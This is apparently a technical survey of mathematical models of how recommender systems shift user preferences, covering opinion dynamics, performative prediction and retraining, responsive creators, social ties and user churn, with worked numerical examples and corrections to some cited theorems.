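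The split between 0 and 1 also depends on what people click on. Under the click rule of Rossi and colleagues, on a scale from −1 to 1, a user at 0.1 is most likely to click on the strongest content on their side, at 1. If people instead preferred content close to their own opinion, and the catalog covered every position, a greedy recommender would show this user content at 0.1. Averaging would then leave the opinion at 0.1, and a user who started at their anchor would never move. So greedy selection shifts users who average only if strong content gets more clicks or the catalog has gaps.

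### How a sharp response makes the middle unstable

The following illustration does not come from any of the papers. An anchored user has an anchor of 0, and every article is at either +1 or −1. The recommender chooses by softmax, with a sharpness of k, so the average position of the content is tanh(kx). This is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and k is its slope at zero. Ignoring random fluctuations, the user's opinion follows

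x(t+1) = β·x(t) + γ·tanh(k·x(t)).

A neutral opinion is always a fixed point, and the slope of the update there is β + γk. The neutral point is asymptotically stable if this slope is below 1, which means

k < (α + γ)/γ.

With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the limit on k is 3. At k = 2, a small disturbance shrinks by 10% per step. At k = 5, it grows by 20% per step at first. A user whose opinion is nudged to 0.01 initially sees +1 articles only 52.5% of the time, but their opinion reaches 0.06 after ten steps and 0.22 after twenty, then levels off near 0.30. After a nudge the other way, it levels off near −0.30.

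Making the recommender even sharper hardly moves these resting points, which sit at ±0.33 when it is fully greedy (k infinite). The anchor limits how far the user can go, while the sharpness of the response determines whether they leave the middle at all. A stronger anchor raises the value of k above which the user leaves the middle, but a fully greedy recommender exceeds any such value.

Users who already lean to one side are harder to move to the other. With an anchor of 0.3 and k = 5, the only resting point is at about 0.53. A second resting point, on the other side of neutral, appears only when k reaches about 15.

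### Three ways to recommend a book

Dandekar and colleagues compare three simplified recommenders over a single recommendation. Half of all books are red and half are blue, representing two sides of an issue. The recommenders do not use the colors. A user's opinion x is the fraction of their books that are red. The recommenders take random walks through the records of who owns which books, going from the user to one of the user's books, then to an owner of that book, then to one of that owner's books.

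SimpleSALSA takes one walk and recommends the book where it ends. SimplePPR takes a huge number of walks and recommends the book where they end most often. SimpleICF picks one of the user's books at random, takes many walks from that book, and recommends the most common endpoint. The three algorithms are modeled on the established methods SALSA, Personalized PageRank and item-based collaborative filtering.

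Let x be the share of a user's books that are red. Dandekar and colleagues call a recommender polarizing if the next book the user accepts is red with probability above x when the user has mostly red books, and below x when the user has mostly blue books. An unbiased user is equally likely to accept a recommended book of either color. A biased user accepts a recommended red book with probability x and a blue one with probability 1 − x.

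The table shows the results of their formulas for a user with 60% red books, in a population whose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The row for random books is an addition, calculated from the same definitions.

| Recommender | Chance that an accepted book is red, unbiased user | Chance that an accepted book is red, biased user |
|---|---|---|
| Random book | 50% | 60% |
| SimpleSALSA | 53% | 63% |
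| SimpleICF | 60% | 69% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% |

SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF are polarizing only if the user is biased. When a biased user is offered random books, the books they accept stay 60% red, so polarization with these two recommenders requires both a biased user and personalized recommendations.

SimplePPR polarizes even unbiased users. It uses the same kind of walk as SimpleSALSA, and in this example 53% of the walks end at red books. SimpleSALSA therefore recommends red books 53% of the time. SimplePPR recommends only the most common endpoint, which is always red because each red book is slightly more likely than each blue one. This sharp choice amplifies a small lean, as in the tanh illustration.

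These results hold in the limit of a very large market. The proof replaces counts, such as the number of people who own two particular books, with their averages, which is reasonable only if most pairs of books have many owners in common. In sparse records, chance could determine the most common endpoint. SimpleICF as written is also flawed because it recommends the starting book, which the user already owns. Everyone on the walk's second step owns that book, so it is the most common endpoint. Excluding it would not change the color of the recommendation in the large-market limit.

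The comparison also stops after one accepted book, so it covers what users buy but not how their tastes or the ownership records change afterward.

### Retraining on data that the model has influenced

Platforms regularly refit their models to recent data, which partly reflect what the previous model recommended. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this process. Predictions are *performative* if they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

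A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data it generates returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower average error when each is evaluated on the data it generates. Retraining is a way to find a stable model, because each round takes the latest data as given. Finding an optimal model requires accounting for how the model changes people's behavior.

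Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and we can adapt their example to clicks. Suppose a user would click on 70% of articles from their own side and 30% of articles from the other side if predictions had no influence. The model predicts a click rate of ½ + θ for the user's own side and ½ − θ for the other side. The predictions affect the user, so the actual rates are ½ ± (0.2 + 0.25θ).

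Each retraining sets the new θ to 0.2 plus a quarter of the old one. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and converges to 0.267. At that point the model predicts a click rate of 76.7% for the user's own side, which is also the actual rate.

The optimal θ is 0.4. This model predicts a click rate of 90% when the actual rate is 80%, yet its mean squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model. Exaggerating the user's leaning makes their behavior more one-sided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. The stable model shifts the click rate by 6.7 percentage points as a side effect of being accurate, while the optimal model shifts it by 10 because the larger shift reduces its error.

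#### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem has three conditions. The data must respond smoothly to the model: if the model's parameters change by some distance, the distribution of the data can change by at most s times that distance. The error must be *strongly convex* in the parameters, so that it curves upward by at least some amount c in every direction. And the gradient of the error can change by at most m per unit of change in the parameters or the data. (Perdomo and colleagues write s, c and m as ε, γ and β.) Retraining then converges to a unique stable model if

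s < c/m.

Each round shrinks the distance to the stable model, multiplying it by at most s·m/c. This is the multi-parameter version of a slope below 1.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

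Every stable model lies within 2·L·s/c of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the error changes with the data. In the click example, this bound allows a gap of 0.5 in θ, and the actual gap is 0.13. The bound can be too large to be useful, however. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem where retraining converges to the model with the highest possible error on the data it generates.

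More importantly for drift, the theorem compares two models, and both may change users' preferences. A platform could have a perfectly stable model of a user even after shifting that user's preferences entirely to one item.

#### Strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when predictions strongly influence the outcomes they predict. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and gives better placement to videos with high predictions. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 2 minutes of watch time, and each predicted minute adds half a minute. Retraining then settles at a prediction of 4 minutes, which is accurate. If each predicted minute added 1.2 minutes, the predictions would grow without limit.

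A penalty on large predictions can prevent this. Hardt proves that with penalty weight δ and feedback strength b, retraining converges from every starting point exactly when |b| < 1 + δ. With b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the prediction settles at 6.7 minutes and stays a third below the 10 minutes that people actually watch.

Quality acts like an anchor here because it is a part of behavior that the recommender cannot change. The final ranking of videos depends only on quality if feedback is equally strong for all of them, but a lower-quality video can rank higher if feedback strength varies. For example, without a penalty, a video with 2 minutes' worth of quality and a feedback strength of 0.2 settles at 2.5 minutes, while one with 1.5 minutes' worth of quality and a strength of 0.6 settles at 3.75 minutes.

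#### Users with memory

In the original theory, people respond only to the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the response also depend on the population's present state, which is closer to how tastes change. A *stable pair* is a model and a population where the population no longer changes under the model, and the model has the lowest possible error on that population.

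Retraining converges to a unique stable pair if s·(1 + m/c) < 1, where s now also limits how strongly the next state depends on the present one. This is stricter than the condition for people without memory. In an example by Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + s·d + s·θ, where d is the present outcome and θ is the prediction. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so the update has a slope of 2s. With s = 0.4, outcomes settle at 5. With s = 0.6, they grow without limit, although the condition for people without memory would allow any s below 1. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models also grows, to 2·L·s/(c·(1 − s)).

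Reinforced tastes don't meet this condition. If one user slightly likes an item and another slightly dislikes it, each exposure to it moves their tastes further apart, so the population's response magnifies small differences.

Even anchored users can fail the condition and still converge. Because m is never smaller than c, the condition requires s to be below ½, and the weight of 0.7 that the example user gives their present opinion already exceeds that limit. Yet if the platform showed this user content at their last measured opinion, the combined slope would be 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and they would return to their anchor. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, partly because it uses one number for two kinds of influence.

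#### Stability without conditions on people

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) assume nothing about how people respond. They use *no-regret* learning methods, whose average error over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that if a platform runs such a method and then picks one of the resulting models at random for each use, the mixture is close to performatively stable. In the alternating example above, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one brings the prediction closer and closer to ½.

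The theorem also covers people with memory, even if their behavior never settles. A sequence of models counts as stable if no single model would have had a noticeably lower average error on the data that actually occurred.

Farina and Perdomo present this as a reason why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. That is true of loops in which the platform keeps replacing a model because it no longer fits, but users' tastes can still drift to extremes. A recommender that drove every user to an extreme would meet the definition if it predicted each click perfectly along the way, because the alternative models are judged on the data this recommender produced, not on what users would have done under a different recommender.

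#### Why matrix factorization falls outside the convergence theorem

Matrix factorization fails the strong convexity condition because its predictions multiply user and item vectors. Suppose each vector is a single number and the true rating is 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the pair halfway between them, (0, 0), predicts 0. If the error were convex, it could not be larger at the midpoint than at both ends. Adding a small penalty on large vectors does not make the error convex.

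*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This helps when different parameter vectors give the same predictions, but the data must still respond smoothly to those predictions. A greedy recommender breaks that requirement because, when two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can switch the top item and change everything the user sees. Softmax avoids the jump, though a sharp softmax still responds strongly to small score changes.

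If the item vectors are fixed and the system learns only the user's vector, a penalty can make the error strongly convex. The remaining unknown is how strongly people respond, which the platform can't determine from its own software.

According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of the three conditions fails. It may still converge. Dean and Morgenstern's greedy recommender, for example, ends up recommending a single item, which makes the user's taste converge to that item.

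### Recommenders that plan ahead

A recommender that plans ahead can accept fewer clicks now in return for more later. Whether this increases drift depends on the model.

In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the Optimal Oracle degrades interests fastest, but it maximizes the speed of degeneration rather than clicks. Planning for clicks in their model would also favor items that change interests quickly. Suppose a user has an interest of 0.5 in each of two items. Each showing moves interest in the first by 0.01 and interest in the second by 0.001. A myopic recommender would rank the two equally. After 1,000 showings, interest in the first would typically be about 8.6, and almost every showing would get a click. Interest in the second would be about 0.8, with a click rate of 69%. A planner would therefore choose the first.

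On the sphere, planning adds very little reward for users who like something in the catalog. Dean and Morgenstern's regret bound shows that a greedy recommender's total reward is within a constant of the highest conceivable total. For the earlier user who starts 60° from the closest item, the difference is at most four or five perfect ratings, so a planner would have almost no reason to steer this user elsewhere.

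Planning makes a large difference for users who dislike everything on offer. In the earlier example with two disliked items, a planner would choose recommendations that change the user's taste, and so make the escape that the greedy recommender never makes.

The result is more mixed for anchored users. If a run of −1 articles has moved the user with an anchor of 0.3 to an opinion of −0.133, a greedy recommender with access to this opinion keeps showing −1 articles and gets a click rate of 56.7%. A planner would switch to +1 articles. It gets about 0.17 fewer expected clicks than the greedy recommender over the first two articles, but it is ahead by the fifth, and its click rate eventually reaches 76.7%. The user ends up at 0.533, which is closer to their anchor than −0.133 but more extreme.

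Planning can also help when tastes never change. In *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025), users leave if they don't like a recommendation. The platform has two equal groups of users and cannot tell them apart. The first group likes one kind of content 79% of the time, and the second group likes it 81% of the time. For another kind, the figures are 95% for the first group and 10% for the second. A myopic platform shows the first kind and gets an average of 4.01 likes per user. Showing the second kind gets 9.55, because the first group stays much longer. The paper proves that the advantage of planning can be arbitrarily large.

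This could look like drift in the platform's data. After one round of the second kind of content, about 90% of the remaining users belong to the group that likes it, although nobody's taste has changed. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a related process in which users who receive no recommendation leave, and the newcomers resemble those who stayed. In their simulation, users in one group had a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation and those in the other had a 40% chance, and the groups went from almost equal in size to very unequal. To separate changes in taste from changes in who is present, a platform has to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

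### What a myopic objective rules out

A myopic recommender responds only to what users like now. It shows the same item to two users with identical current tastes, even if one is easily influenced and the other never changes. A recommender that plans ahead might treat them differently. A myopic objective therefore rules out choosing content for its effect on later taste, such as repeatedly showing someone an item they dislike until they come to like another.

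Optimizing immediate clicks can still cause drift as a side effect, because content influences the user regardless of why the recommender chose it. In many of these models, that influence also raises later clicks, so the drift can look planned.

A company can also reintroduce planning when it tunes its software. Suppose it tests two myopic recommenders for several months on users with an anchor of 0.3, one exploring 5% of the time and the other 25%, and keeps whichever gets more clicks. By the formulas of Rossi and colleagues, if the +1 side leads, the first gets about 13 more clicks per 100 articles, and about 45% of that difference comes from its having moved users further. Neither recommender takes later tastes into account, but by selecting on clicks, the company favors the one that changed tastes more.

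## The third dispute: whether the results survive when creators and friends also respond

Most of the theorems so far concern one user and a catalog that never changes. On a real platform, a cooking channel whose viewers prefer baking will probably post more baking, friends pass on what they have seen, and people who get poor recommendations stop coming back. The single-user theorems hold all of this constant. The whole system is at a fixed point only when users, creators and friends have all stopped changing.

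Creators who respond to users can reduce drift. Under biased assimilation, repeatedly recommending a fixed item 60° from a user's taste turns their taste by 60°. If the item instead comes from a creator who moves toward the user as strongly as the user moves toward the creator, the user's taste turns by only 30°. With many users, however, each creator responds to a whole audience chosen by the recommender.

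### Creators who follow their audience

Lin and colleagues describe every user and every creator by a vector of length one. At each step, the recommender shows each user one creator. A user u who sees creator v changes by

u(t+1) = u(t) + η_u · f · v(t), rescaled to length one.

This is biased assimilation with the affinity replaced by f, which can be any reaction with the same sign. The creator then responds to everyone who saw the content:

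v(t+1) = v(t) + η_c · (average of ±u(t) over those users), rescaled to length one.

The sign is plus for users who like the content and minus for users who dislike it. With η_c = 0.1, a creator at 0° whose only viewer is a fan at 60° moves about 5° toward the fan. If the only viewer were instead a critic at 120°, the creator would move the same distance in the opposite direction, away from the critic.

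The main theorem is that, from almost every starting state, all users and creators end up arbitrarily close to a single direction or its opposite, regardless of the number of topics. This includes consensus, where they all end up near the same direction. The theorem requires every creator to have at least a fixed positive chance of reaching every user at every step. The step size η_u must be below ½, and η_c can be at most half the product of η_u and the smallest possible size of f.

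That smallest size must be positive, which excludes ordinary biased assimilation, where a weak affinity causes a weak reaction. Lin and colleagues used ordinary biased assimilation for their simulated users, and nearly all runs still polarized.

The proof has two parts. First, once every user and creator is close to one direction or its opposite, no later recommendation can move them away. Second, from almost any other state, some sequence of recommendations leads there by gathering all the users and all but one of the creators, then bringing in the last creator. Since every recommendation has a positive chance, such a sequence will eventually occur.

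This last step needs a single limit on sequence length that holds for all states, but the printed lemma guarantees only that each sequence is finite. The minimum reaction size probably provides this limit, because it rules out the very slow starts that made the three-topic case hard for Alidou and colleagues.

The theorem does not establish how quickly the system polarizes. For 100 users, 50 creators and a softmax with a sharpness of 1, the proof's lower bound on the chance of any one prescribed step is about 10^(−257), but simulated systems of this size polarized within 1,000 steps.

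#### Why added variety fails and narrow selection helps

Platforms often boost items unlike those a user has recently seen, or choose a small share of recommendations at random. When content is fixed, randomness can limit drift, as it does for Rossi and colleagues' anchored users. In this model, where creators also respond, every creator still has some chance of reaching every user, so the theorem applies and the system polarizes.

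Adding variety to recommendations can even speed up polarization. If all creators reach much the same mix of users, they respond by moving in similar directions. In the simulations, polarization was fastest when recommendations were least personalized.

A recommender that shows each user only the k most relevant creators never shows that user the others. If the creators form tight groups of at least k and each user is close to one group, then each user's k most relevant creators are all in that group, and the user sees nothing from outside it. Lin and colleagues prove that with n creators, there are arrangements of n/k groups (rounded down) that last forever, which means ten groups for 50 creators and k = 5. They do not prove that the system ever reaches such an arrangement. The evidence for that comes from simulations.

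The artificial runs used 100 users, 50 creators and ten-dimensional vectors. The MovieLens runs used 2,000 users and 2,000 creators, with 16-dimensional starting vectors from a model fitted to the MovieLens film ratings. The table gives the average absolute inner product between creators, which is 1 when all creators are identical or opposite. It would be about 0.27 in the artificial runs and 0.20 in the MovieLens runs if creators pointed in random directions.

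| Artificial data: creators available to each user | Score | MovieLens: creators available to each user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 1.00 | 2,000 (all) | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 10 | 0.20 |

With the narrowest selection, creators end up as spread out as random directions, but each user sees nearly identical content. In the synthetic runs, the variance within each user's recommendations was 0.42 with all 50 creators available and zero with ten or fewer.

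However, the figure of 0.42 is misleading. If the population has split into two equal and opposite camps, a softmax with a sharpness of 1 gives each user 88% of their content from their own camp and 12% from the other. The variance of that mixture is 0.42, so a completely polarized system got the best score for variety.

Leaving out only the creators a user dislikes did not help. When the recommender chose evenly among the rest, nearly all creators converged to the same direction, because only attraction remained. Restricting the choice to creators within 45° of the user worked much better, with a score of 0.33.

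Dean and Morgenstern's finding that greedy recommendations produce many separate clusters therefore still holds in these simulations. But a varied catalog is no longer enough to preserve variety, because the creators move. This happens because the simulations assume that every creator can reach every user and that people react against what they dislike. Polarization was also weaker when some entries of the users' vectors stayed fixed, which works somewhat like an anchor.

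### Friends who see something else

In Schüepp and colleagues' model, each user sees one creator at a time, and the anchored average includes friends' opinions. Creators also have anchors, which they average with their present content and their audience's opinions.

Their lemma that a greedy recommender never moves a user to a different creator assumes that users have no friends and creators never change. Suppose a user gives a weight of 0.2 to an anchor of 0.1, 0.5 to their present opinion, 0.2 to a friend and 0.1 to the creator. The only creators are at −1 and +1, and the friend's opinion stays at −0.8. The recommender starts with the creator at +1, but the friend pulls the user below zero in two steps. The recommender then switches to the creator at −1, and the user settles at −0.48. If the friend's weight had gone to the user's present opinion instead, the user would have stayed with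 the first creator and settled at 0.4.

Creators who respond can also break the lock-in. If a creator at 0.5 follows other viewers to 0.9, a user at 0.2 may now be closer to a different creator at −0.2.

Schüepp and colleagues also prove that if each user keeps the same creator forever, opinions converge to a weighted average of the anchors of users and creators. Anchored users therefore still settle when friends and responsive creators are added, provided that these assignments stay fixed. Once users have friends, the lemma no longer guarantees that assignments stay fixed, so there is no proof that opinions settle under the full greedy system.

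#### When friends counteract the recommender

The proof of the same theorem shows only that the weights on social ties and recommendations add up to 1, so more weight on one leaves less for the other. The theorem describes the two as opposing forces, but whether friends counteract the recommender depends on what those friends see.

Friends limit each other's drift only if their recommendations differ. For example, suppose two friends have the weights above and anchors at 0. If the recommender shows both of them +1, they settle at 0.33, where each would have settled alone. If it shows one +1 and the other −1, they settle at 0.14 and −0.14.

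The proposed remedy is for the recommender to match the average opinion of everyone within d steps of the user in the social network, rather than the user's own opinion. Setting d to 0 gives the greedy recommender. Schüepp and colleagues simulated 50 creators and 600 users, each user with about 11 connections, mostly to people with similar opinions. At d = 3, clustering fell sharply while content stayed close to users' own opinions. At d = 6, clustering was lower still, but users were much less satisfied. With about 21 connections per user, even the greedy recommender produced less clustering. A second experiment used real friendships among 4,039 people on Facebook, with artificial opinions.

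This seems to contradict the finding that broader recommendations polarize people. Users in this model average and have anchors, whereas users in Lin and colleagues' model move away from what they dislike. The two teams also judge similar outcomes differently. In both sets of simulations, showing users fewer creators produced more clusters. Lin and colleagues count many clusters as diversity, while Schüepp and colleagues count tight, well-separated clusters as a failure. A population gathered around 50 different creators could score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

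### Recommendations that people reject

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, study users who discount content far from their own view. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the recommender wants to bring everyone to 1. The new opinion of user i is

a · (weighted average over the user's network) + (1 − a) · u · e^(−α(u − x)²),

where x is the user's present opinion, u is the position of the recommended content, and a larger α makes users more selective. There are no anchors.

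Suppose first that everyone gets the same content at every step. If everyone's opinion equals u, nobody moves, so this is always a fixed point. It is the only one, and everyone converges to it, if

u < e^(1/2) / √(2α).

The recommendation term has a slope in x of at most √(2α) · u · e^(−1/2), and averaging over the network never magnifies differences. When this bound is below 1, each update brings any two possible states of the population closer together, so the population converges to the same state wherever it starts. For α = 4, the condition is u < 0.583.

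The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For α = 4, a second stable consensus appears only when u passes 0.7835. Between the two values, u is still the only possible consensus, but the proof does not guarantee convergence. Grünter and colleagues conjecture that permanent disagreement is impossible if users give their network enough weight.

When the recommended content's position, u, is above 0.7835, a stronger recommendation can be worse than a weaker one. Suppose α is 4 and everyone starts at 0.5. Content at u = 0.75 raises them all to 0.75. Content at u = 0.9 lowers them to about 0.05, because they start below a tipping point at about 0.55. Content at u = 1 lowers them to about 0.02.

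This reversal depends on how the formula treats a rejected recommendation. Rejected content contributes almost zero to the new opinion, and zero is also the neutral position, so rejection pulls users toward neutral instead of leaving them where they are. If the unused weight went to the user's present opinion, a population in agreement would always move toward u, though more slowly when u was far away. The second consensus would disappear, and strong recommendations would no longer be counterproductive.

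#### Moving people one small step at a time

The recommender can avoid the problem by choosing content slightly ahead of each user. For α = 4, the best choice is about 0.35 for a neutral user and 0.68 for a user at 0.5. Grünter and colleagues prove that this policy brings every user to 1 from any starting point, and that no other policy gets the population closer to 1 by any given time. They call the policy greedy because it makes the most progress toward the target at each step, but it isn't designed to maximize clicks.

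If the platform isn't sure how selective users are, it can assume the highest plausible α. Everyone still reaches the target, though more slowly. If it assumes too low a value, it may recommend content too far from users' opinions and never get them to the target.

In the model of Rossi and colleagues, no sequence of articles could move a user outside a range set by the user's anchor. Here there are no anchors, so a recommender can move an entire population to the end of the scale. Friends who have not moved yet can slow a user down, but nothing stops the group as a whole from moving.

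### Recommending similar people to each other

Some recommenders suggest people instead of content. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) models a system in which each user adopts an average of their own opinion and those of everyone the recommender considers similar. Users have opinions on m items, each ranging from 0 to 1. One version of the model counts two users as similar if the distance between their opinion vectors is at most √m · (1 − ε), and another does so if the cosine of the angle between the vectors is at least ε.

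A small change in the cutoff can have a large effect. Suppose three users have opinions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on an item. If the recommender connects users whose opinions are up to 0.35 apart, the outer two move to 0.35 and 0.65. All three are then connected, and they agree at 0.5 at the next step. With a cutoff of 0.25, no users are connected, so their opinions never change.

Chen and colleagues show that in the distance version, opinions stop changing after a finite number of steps. In the angle version, the largest angle between any two users never increases, because each new opinion is a positive mixture of existing ones. In both versions, the population ends up in consensus or in separate groups.

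The distance version also has a limit on the number of final groups. The proof divides each item's scale into ⌊1/(1 − ε) + 1⌋ equal parts, where the brackets mean rounding down. Two users in the same cell of the resulting grid are always close enough to connect, so each cell can hold at most one final group. With m items, the grid has ⌊1/(1 − ε) + 1⌋ᵐ cells, so there can be at most that many groups.

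The theorem as printed is false because it leaves out the power m. With two items and ε = 0.5, it gives a limit of three groups instead of the correct nine. Four users at the corners of the square are too far apart to connect, so they form four groups, which is more than the printed limit.

In the angle version, the limit is the number of directions that fit with every pair further apart than the cutoff angle. For two items and ε = 0.97, the cutoff is about 14°, and at most seven groups fit between 0° and 90°. (The printed condition for this limit has its inequality reversed, though the proof has it the right way round.)

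In simulations with Yelp ratings, 14 users reached consensus with a distance cutoff of 0.9 but ended up in several groups with a cutoff of 0.4. At 0.1, nobody's opinion changed, because the ratings were too coarse for different opinions to be that close.

Clusters therefore still appear when the recommender suggests people rather than items, but Alidou and colleagues' theorem that exchanging opinions produces two opposed camps does not apply. The theorem requires repulsion, meaning that users can move away from each other, and some chance of contact between every pair. This model has no repulsion, and the recommender can cut off contact between groups completely.

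### Users who leave

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) keeps every user's taste fixed and lets arrival rates change. Users belong to a majority group or a niche group, and each group prefers a different kind of item. The recommender predicts a user's group from a vector of features and refits its model much faster than users change their habits. A correct prediction makes members of the user's group slightly more likely to return, and a wrong one makes them less likely to. On average, a group's arrival rate rises if the recommender serves it correctly more than half the time.

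Let M and N be the weights of the majority and the niche in the platform's data, each equal to the group's share of all users times its arrival rate. Let m and n be the groups' average feature vectors. The conditions in the paper then reduce to two inequalities. The niche group's arrival rate rises if

N · (n·n) > M · (m·n),

and the majority's rises if

M · (m·m) > N · (m·n).

The inner products include an adjustment for how widely the features vary, which itself depends on the arrival rates.

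The platform can never drive both groups away at once. For both rates to fall, both inequalities would have to fail strictly, and multiplying them would give (m·n)² > (m·m)(n·n), which is impossible for any two vectors. If m·n stays negative, meaning the groups' features point in broadly opposite directions, both inequalities hold and both groups stay.

If m·n is positive, the niche group can disappear. Suppose m·m and n·n are fixed at 1 and m·n at 0.5. When both groups arrive at the same rate, the niche group starts to leave once the majority exceeds two-thirds of all users. With a 60% majority at the maximum arrival rate of 1, the niche group's rate climbs to 1 if it is above 0.75 and falls to zero if it is below. The majority can also leave: its rate falls to zero if it is below one-third while the niche group's rate is 1. The system therefore has three stable resting points: one with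 both groups, one with only the majority and one with only the niche group. Shashidhar and colleagues also give more complicated conditions under which some range of majority shares keeps both groups even though their features overlap.

A group can grow at first and still disappear. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of equal size start with an arrival rate of 0.5. Both rates rise at first, but the first group's rises faster. When the rates reach about 0.60 and 0.51, the second group begins to decline, and it eventually disappears. This can happen to a group that is not a minority because the strength of its features also affects how well the model fits it.

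Fixed tastes are the strongest possible anchor, so the conclusion that anchors limit individual drift still holds, though trivially. But when users can leave, anchors do not preserve the variety of tastes among those who remain. The conclusion that they do assumed everyone stays. The remedy proposed by Schüepp and colleagues, which brings clusters together but reduces satisfaction, makes the same assumption. If dissatisfied users left, the platform could lose the people whose views the remedy was meant to connect. For their own model, Shashidhar and colleagues suggest equalizing the recommender's error rates across groups, which reduced the loss of niche users in simulations.

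They also analyzed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, counting users as gone after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who listened mainly to niche music left, compared with about a quarter of those who listened mainly to popular music. Users who left had tended to click on items lower in the list, which suggests that the top recommendations suited them less well. But it is impossible to tell from the logs whether poor recommendations caused the departures, since niche listeners might have left because the catalog had less of what they wanted. The prediction that niche listeners will disappear altogether comes from simulating the fitted model, not from following users for longer.
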